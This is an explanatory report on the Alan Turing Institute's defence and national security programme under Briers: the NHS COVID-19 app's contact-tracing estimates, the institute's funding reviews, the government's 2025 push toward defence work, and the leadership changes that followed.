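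This is a large improvement, but the test was small and fairly easy, and it left out distances between six and ten feet. Participants may also have strayed from their instructions. On a second data set, from places such as supermarkets and public transport, the models that learned from data did better than the model that had done best on the first test. Lovett and colleagues did not recommend either type over the other. The worst errors came from phones in the pockets of people sitting down, which seemed farther away than they were, and phones in people's hands, which seemed closer.

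### How many infections the app prevented

An update in October 2020 added a version of this method to the app. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, report that the app then sent 2.9 times as many notifications for each infected user, and that its estimated effect on infections grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. The same release also lowered the threshold for sending a warning, so these increases can't be attributed to better distance estimates alone.

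For the app's first year, to September 2021, Kendall and colleagues estimated that contact tracing through the app prevented about 1 million cases, 44,000 hospitalisations and 9,600 deaths. The plausible ranges were 450,000 to 1.4 million cases, 20,000 to 60,000 hospitalisations and 4,600 to 13,000 deaths. For each day, they multiplied five quantities:

- the number of notifications
- the share of notified people who were infected
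- the share of their infectious period that remained before they would have found out some other way
- how far they reduced risky contact with others
- the number of later infections that each contact would have set off.

Suppose the app notifies 1,000 people and 6% of them are infected, in line with the estimate for late 2020. Suppose also that those infected have half of their infectious period left and cut risky contact by 60%, and that each prevented infection would have led to a chain of five cases. The app then prevents 1,000 × 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 5 = 90 cases. Kendall and colleagues then applied each wave's hospitalisation and death rates to the cases prevented.

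The app's records provided the number of notifications and some evidence on how many people were infected, but how people behaved after a notification was much less certain. The researchers assumed that users cut risky contact by 60% before the Delta variant and 40% after it. The published ranges mostly reflect the wide margins on those two figures. The researchers also assumed that app users and the people they would have infected faced the same risk of severe illness as the rest of England, and that nothing else about the country's response would have changed without the app.

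Some of the choices probably made the estimate too low. For instance, not every infected person reported a test through the app, and the calculation left out people who became more careful simply because they had the app. An earlier analysis, which Briers co-authored, compared areas with different levels of app use and found an effect about twice as large as this type of model did. That comparison is probably the source of the Alan Turing Institute's published figure of 600,000 cases prevented between October and December 2020 alone. The comparison could have captured indirect benefits of the app, but also the effects of other differences between the areas.

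Kendall and colleagues also did not weigh these benefits against the burden of isolation. The app sent about 7 million notifications in its first year, roughly seven for every case it is estimated to have prevented, and many recipients had not caught the virus.

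## How Briers described the programme and what later reviews found

### Briers's own words

Briers's best-documented public statement about his work at the Turing dates from May 2019, when the institute and Cranfield University announced his professorship. He said he was excited to combine their expertise to tackle cyber security and modern slavery, and to help with "keeping our nation secure". According to FE News, he also spoke in general terms of driving "scientific and real-world impact".

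Cyber security and national security are unsurprising goals for the director of a programme with GCHQ and the MOD. Modern slavery, which includes forced labour and human trafficking, is mainly a matter for the police. Data analysis could help them, for instance by finding a phone number that appears in hundreds of suspicious job adverts. But the announcement mentions no such project, so Briers may have been describing an ambition rather than existing work.

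He was also due to give the opening keynote at a national security science forum in Canberra on 9 May, part of the Safeguarding Australia Summit. His subject, "Artificial Intelligence and Conflict", was more military than anything in the Cranfield statement. The title could refer to forecasting wars, which the programme had worked on, or to using AI to fight them. The University of Exeter wrote the notice for his talk there that July in the third person, so it is weaker evidence of how Briers himself described the programme.

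Little is on record about Briers's views on the risks of AI. He did not mention them in the Cranfield statement, and the Canberra keynote would have been a natural occasion to discuss them. In his scientific writing, he was more open about limitations. In 2020, for example, he and his co-authors admitted that the NHS COVID-19 app's risk score had no clear meaning. But that doubt was about one formula and does not show what he thinks about autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

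### The programme's official aims

The official aims are broader than anything in Briers's statement. In October 2021 the Alan Turing Institute listed three:

- to help defence and national security agencies keep people safe
- to safeguard privacy and security for individuals, organisations and businesses
- to contribute to the global good by helping societies around the world benefit from emerging technology.

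Briers's phrase about keeping the nation secure fits the first aim, and his mention of cyber security fits the second. He didn't mention privacy. Work on modern slavery could fit any of the three aims.

The aims can also conflict, because intelligence agencies keep people safe partly by collecting and analysing information about them. A method that links one person's accounts on several websites could help an agency find a terrorist, but it could also help someone identify a journalist's source. The institute did not explain how the programme would choose in such a case. The programme might have declined the work, restricted who could use the method, or left the decision to the agency, and each choice would affect privacy differently.

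### What outsiders can check

To show that its research made anyone safer, the programme would need evidence that a method worked, that a partner used it, and that the partner did better with it than without it. Outsiders can often judge the method from published papers and code, but they usually depend on the partner's account of whether it was used and whether it helped.

In *AI and data science*, a page on its work with outside organisations, Dstl described the Turing's work on detecting anthrax and nerve agents. It suggested that using machine learning to find such substances on surfaces "could be safer and more efficient than current methods". This is a reasonable hope rather than a result. To test it, an outsider would need to know how often a detector missed a dangerous substance and how often it raised a false alarm, on real surfaces and in bad conditions. Dstl has a good reason to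 keep such figures secret, since an attacker could use them to choose a substance that the detector misses.

A summary of the defence partnership that EPSRC printed with its review of the institute mentions modelling tools to "help track violent criminals" but gives no error rates. The public has a strong interest in how often such tools point to the wrong person. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding these rates in policing, because police forces could usually publish overall figures without revealing anything about individual suspects.

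Outsiders may also struggle to judge the software that the Turing does release. The EPSRC review panel heard concern that the institute had no single system for checking the quality of its advice and technology. The panel recommended that the Turing state the "technology readiness level" of any code it publishes, meaning how far the code has progressed from idea to proven product. Without this, someone who downloads a program for defending computer networks can't easily tell whether it is ready for a real network or only for a simulation. The recommendation applied to the whole institute, but it matters especially for defence, where mistakes can be dangerous and users can rarely discuss them in public.

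The partners could see results that outsiders couldn't, so their continued investment is indirect evidence that they found the work useful. But an agency may value a partnership for other reasons, such as early contact with people it might recruit. The officials who commissioned the work may also have judged it. The strongest published evidence of benefit from anything connected with the programme is still the estimate for the NHS COVID-19 app, which had no defence purpose.

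### The case for an open partnership

Agencies need data science whether or not the Turing helps them. If they relied only on their own staff and contractors, outsiders would probably see even less of the work. Under the partnership, university researchers published some methods for others to criticise, and the public at least knew the relationship existed. Academics could also decide whether to take part.

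The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which the Turing launched in 2022, is probably the best example of what openness can add. It brings policymakers together with researchers from many disciplines, and has published work on open-source intelligence and on disinformation in the Russia-Ukraine war. The EPSRC panel praised it for having an impact in an area of government need. But CETaS began after Briers had left, and policy papers are much easier to publish than tools for intelligence work.

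A publicly acknowledged partnership can still include confidential work. MI5's role remained undisclosed for years, and even a complete list of partners would not show how they used the results. Working with a well-known public institute can also make an agency's projects look more thoroughly scrutinised than they are.

The panel itself objected that "there may be a tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation". Responsible innovation means trying to foresee the harm that research could do, listening to the people it could affect, and changing course if necessary. Researchers can do some of this in secret, but they can't easily consult people who don't know the project exists.

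The panel mentioned the tension only as a possibility and gave no example of harm. It wanted the Turing to consider how the priorities of different partners interact, and to apply its own findings on ethics to its research as standard practice. Jean Innes, then the institute's chief executive, welcomed the recommendations in her written response but did not address the point about defence.

### A new defence centre

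Government support for the programme grew soon after Briers left. The MOD published an AI strategy for defence in June 2022. The next month, six months after Tim Watson took over, Dstl and the Turing launched a centre for defence AI research. Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) says that the money came through the MOD's chief scientific adviser and that the partners expected to create at least five to eight academic posts from that September.

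The new centre was to work on problems that arise in many military uses of AI. One was how to train a system from very few examples, since an army may have millions of photographs of ordinary vehicles but only a handful of an enemy's newest vehicle. Other topics included war games, managing many sensors at once, the limits of AI models, and ethics. Glen Hart of Dstl, who had praised the Data Study Group in 2018, said the centre would focus on developing and applying AI ethically in defence.

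The launch is fairly good evidence that the MOD valued the Turing, because the department was committing new money after five years of experience with it. The launch doesn't show which results had persuaded the MOD. The Turing was also not the department's only choice, since a consortium led by the University of Exeter had launched a separate Defence Data Research Centre a month earlier.

### The EPSRC review and the £100 million award

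In March 2023 the Turing published a new strategy, Turing 2.0, which made defence and national security one of three "grand challenges", alongside health and the environment. Two years later, ministers demanded that the institute put defence first.

The EPSRC panel examined the institute that year and found strong evidence of high-quality research. It mainly criticised the institute's governance. Every board member could veto decisions, which had made some decisions slow and difficult, and the five founding universities had too much influence for a national institute. The panel made further core funding conditional on a new governance structure, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan. When EPSRC published the review in March 2024, Innes said the institute had already substantially updated its constitution.

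The panel did not assess the defence programme's results separately, though it supported defence as a grand challenge and cited advice to the MOD as an example of the Turing's national role. An annex includes the defence partnership among five "Jewels in the Crown", but that label comes from a list supplied to the panel. The auditors' worst finding was that the Turing could not show that some staff costs matched the hours worked. That finding concerned projects funded by UKRI, so it does not show how the institute spent GCHQ's money.

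A review of the defence programme alone would also have needed a more independent panel. Two of the six external members besides the chair came from Dstl, a partner in the programme. The chair, Nick Jennings, ran Loughborough University, where Watson had worked before he joined the Turing. Their knowledge of the field may have helped, and there is no sign that they influenced the review improperly.

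The panel recommended at least £15 million a year in core funding. UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* describes a five-year award, or £20 million a year, a third more than the panel's minimum. Westminster Brief's *Science and Innovation* records that a minister later gave the House of Lords the same annual figure for 2024 to 2029. UKRI praised the Turing's "long and successful record of collaboration" with defence and security agencies but gave no examples. The award was for the whole institute, and UKRI did not announce how much would go to defence.

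### The demand to put defence first

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the Turing proposing that it change its leadership and concentrate on defence, national security and "sovereign" AI (technology that the UK controls itself). *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (Claridge, 2025) reports that he made future government funding depend on "delivery of the vision" in his letter. Employees had already alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding if it did not do more defence research. The condition in the letter was milder than the alleged threat, but the difference is small for an institute that depends so heavily on public money.

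The EPSRC panel had argued less than two years earlier that a national institute should be independent and impartial. Kyle's letter was in tension with that principle, since the Turing is legally a charity with its own trustees. The counterargument is that ministers answer to voters for public spending and may decide what it should buy. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty* reports that Kyle acknowledged the institute's independence but said it needed to deliver value for money.

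The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted more drastic change, calling for the Turing to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up". According to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025), it accused the institute of spreading itself too thin and ignoring defence and national security. The first charge was plausible given how many subjects the Turing covered, but the second was exaggerated because the institute had by then run a defence programme for eight years.

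Innes and Doug Gurr, the chair, replied on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" defence work and build closer relationships with the defence and security community, including at board level. They called this "our duty" at a time of national need, but said the institute would continue work on the environment and health where it served the government's aims and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) presented the reply as agreement to the government's demand.

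Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer with a long-standing interest in AI policy, welcomed some defence work but objected to the scale of the change. He told Times Higher Education that it was "just extraordinary" to make defence "virtually the exclusive domain" of the Turing. In the magazine's article, *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, a spokesperson for the institute pointed to the health and environment work that would continue. This answered the claim that defence would be virtually the only focus, but not the wider worry about what the country would lose. If the national institute gives up a subject, universities may continue the research but may find it harder to bring in specialists from several institutions.

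The closest thing to a ministerial verdict on the defence programme came in September, when Lord Vallance said in answer to a parliamentary question that Kyle's reforms would "build on the institute's existing strengths". This implies that the government thought well of the Turing's security work, or at least saw it as worth expanding. But as a minister defending a policy, he had an obvious reason to say so, and he cited no results.

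### Upheaval at the institute

In August 2025 whistleblowers complained to the Charity Commission that the Turing's leaders had misused public funds, created a toxic working environment and failed to deliver on the charity's mission. Press accounts did not link these allegations to the defence programme. Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, saying it was the right time for new leadership. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) connected her departure with the political pressure to switch to defence, although the complaint and staff unrest also preceded her resignation.

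The institute announced a new research programme in late October. The programme kept the three areas from 2023, and Horton (2025) writes in *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* that each has "high-impact missions". The institute also appointed Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore, to review how it could support the government's ambitions for AI in defence, national security and intelligence.

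As part of the change, the Turing had cut or completed 78 projects. Some had finished, and the institute planned to spin others out to continue elsewhere, so the total is a better measure of how much the institute narrowed its work than of how much research was lost. It also does not show how many people or how much money moved to defence.

### The reviews of 2026

UKRI published its own review of the institute over Easter weekend 2026. The reviewers recognised scientific excellence but concluded that the Turing's value for money and overall strategic alignment were "not yet satisfactory". According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, they recommended stronger governance, an agreed way to measure value for money, and a "single purpose mission" with national resilience, security and defence at its core.

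This recommendation went further than the October programme, in which defence was one of three areas, and it strengthened Clement-Jones's objection. It also makes the verdict on value for money hard to apply to the defence programme, because the reviewers were dissatisfied with the institute as a whole but wanted more of its security work. They may have thought this work was better than the rest, or that the country needed it more. The second reason would hold even if the existing programme were mediocre.

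The reviewers also wanted the Turing to reinstate external scientific advice and scrutiny, which implies that it had let these lapse. Restoring them could help especially with secret projects, because advisers with security clearance can examine work that other scientists can't. The reviewers also recommended giving key stakeholders seats on the board. If those stakeholders include the defence agencies, the Turing's customers will have more influence over it, which would make independent advice even more important.

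George Williamson became chief executive in May. His background fitted the review's direction, as he had run the government unit that builds gadgets for British spy agencies. Gurr had left as the institute's chair around Easter to chair the Competition and Markets Authority. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* therefore described an institute that was changing both its chair and its chief executive. UKRI gave the new leadership until September to produce a plan and measures of success, which independent assessors would examine.

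The defence programme continued to expand. In July 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised a permanent post, with a salary of up to £77,761, in a new centre called AI for Data-Driven Advantage. The centre's work includes research on deploying AI in defence, which is closer to practical application than most of the programme's published research. However, a job advert is evidence only of what the institute intends to do.

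By October, Williamson was calling "national resilience" the institute's main focus. In an interview with *The Guardian*, he said this included protecting critical systems and detecting disinformation backed by foreign states. He also wanted the UK to have some AI it could use without anyone's permission. The US had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's leading models in June, and Williamson argued that Britain should not rely solely on systems that it couldn't inspect or that others could switch off. He accepted that the Turing couldn't match the budgets of the largest AI companies, but thought it could build smaller models for British start-ups.

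Williamson has been more forthcoming than Briers about the risks of AI. In an interview, he doubted claims that AI could wipe out humanity and said he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages that some people in the industry quote (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). His main concern was dependence on foreign suppliers. Williamson arrived as chief executive more than four years after Briers had left, and his views are no guide to what Briers thought.

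On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* reported a more favourable review, which found "positive progress" on value for money and judged the institute to be on the right trajectory. The timing suggests that this was the independent assessment UKRI had promised. The review found progress rather than success, and seven months is a short time to turn round a research institute. It again assessed the Turing as a whole, so the defence programme had become central to the institute's future without a published review of its own results.
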